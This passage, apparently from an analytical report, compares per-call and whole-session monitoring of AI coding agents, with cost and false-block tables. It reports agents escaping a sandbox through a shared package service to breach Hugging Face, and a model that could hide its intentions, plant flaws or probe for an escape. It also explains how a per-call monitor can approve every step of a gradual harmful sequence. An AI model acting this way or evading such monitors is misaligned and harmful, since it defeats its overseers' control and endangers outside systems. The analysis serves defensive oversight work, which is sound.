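Finally, Auto-review never receives the actions that stay inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of the snapshot. A model hiding its intentions could use those actions to insert a flaw into a program that the company will later run elsewhere, or to search patiently for a way out of the sandbox.

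These are strong reasons to let a supervisor read everything, but not to make every call wait for a verdict. A supervisor that judges each call separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence, while one that reviews only the final upload may catch the sequence if its transcript includes the earlier steps. Detecting gradual harm depends mostly on how much of the session the supervisor reads, which is a separate choice from how many calls trigger a review.

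### OpenAI's broad monitoring

OpenAI monitors much more of its own agents' work than Auto-review does. By March 2026, it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor checked sessions afterward and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real session triggered a highest-severity alert. The monitor also flagged every incident that employees reported separately, but that is a limited test because employees report only what they notice.

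In July, OpenAI described a faster monitor, which it developed after pausing access to the model that had split the token. The monitor follows the whole sequence of actions during a session and can pause the work and alert the user. OpenAI replayed some earlier sessions with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more misaligned actions. It rated everything they missed as low severity, including a command that would have killed every process the model could reach on one machine if the command had not timed out. OpenAI published no catch rate or false alarm rate.

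That same month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had no direct internet access but got out through a shared service for software packages. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the test ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session that OpenAI tested.

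This suggests that narrow review could have stopped much of the attack if it had been switched on. It also shows the danger of exempting a whole kind of work, since OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal coding and the attack came from research.

OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload that connects a model to tools. Unlike Auto-review, the monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

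That claim was made in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool had already alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Even if OpenAI responds within the hour its targets allow, an agent that makes one call every ten seconds could make 360 calls in that time.

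Monitoring on this scale is also expensive. OpenAI says it is putting significantly more computing power into it, but gives no figure.

### Combining narrow and broad review

An operator can review risky calls before they run and have a supervisor read the whole session afterwards. The table applies this approach to the 50-call session from earlier sections, with one second of delay per review and a false block rate of 0.4%. It assumes four of the 50 calls are reviewed, or 8%, which is close to the 7.2% in OpenAI's snapshot.

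| | All 50 calls before execution | 4 calls before execution | 4 calls before execution, whole session afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cost on Sonnet 5, with caching | 25 cents | 7 cents | 13 cents |
| Delay | 50 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
| Chance of at least one false block | 18% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The combination costs about half as much as reviewing every call before execution, and it keeps nearly all the reduction in delay and false blocks. The real advantage is probably somewhat smaller. Risky calls are harder to judge, so the supervisor may wrongly block more than 0.4% of them. The later review would cost more if it also covered the agent's reasoning, and someone has to investigate its false alarms.

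Calls that can't be undone, or that send data out of the workspace, should wait for a verdict even if they are rarely harmful, because the later review would come too late. The later review can then look for sabotaged code, attempts to escape the sandbox and other problems that build up over many calls.

The combination depends on a sandbox that the agent can't leave unnoticed. Otherwise, the agent's most dangerous calls may run before any supervisor reads them. Operators who can't enforce that boundary have a stronger reason to review every call before it runs. For example, an agent that uses dozens of outside tools may have no sandbox around them and no reliable information about what each one does.

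The later review can also test the exemptions. If it keeps finding harm in a kind of call that runs without prior review, the operator should start reviewing that kind before execution. Finding no harm is weaker evidence. Even if a supervisor with no misses checked 3,000 exempt calls and found nothing harmful, the true rate of harmful calls could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, the rate that made the database command worth reviewing. A small sample is therefore not enough to justify exempting calls that could do as much damage as that command.
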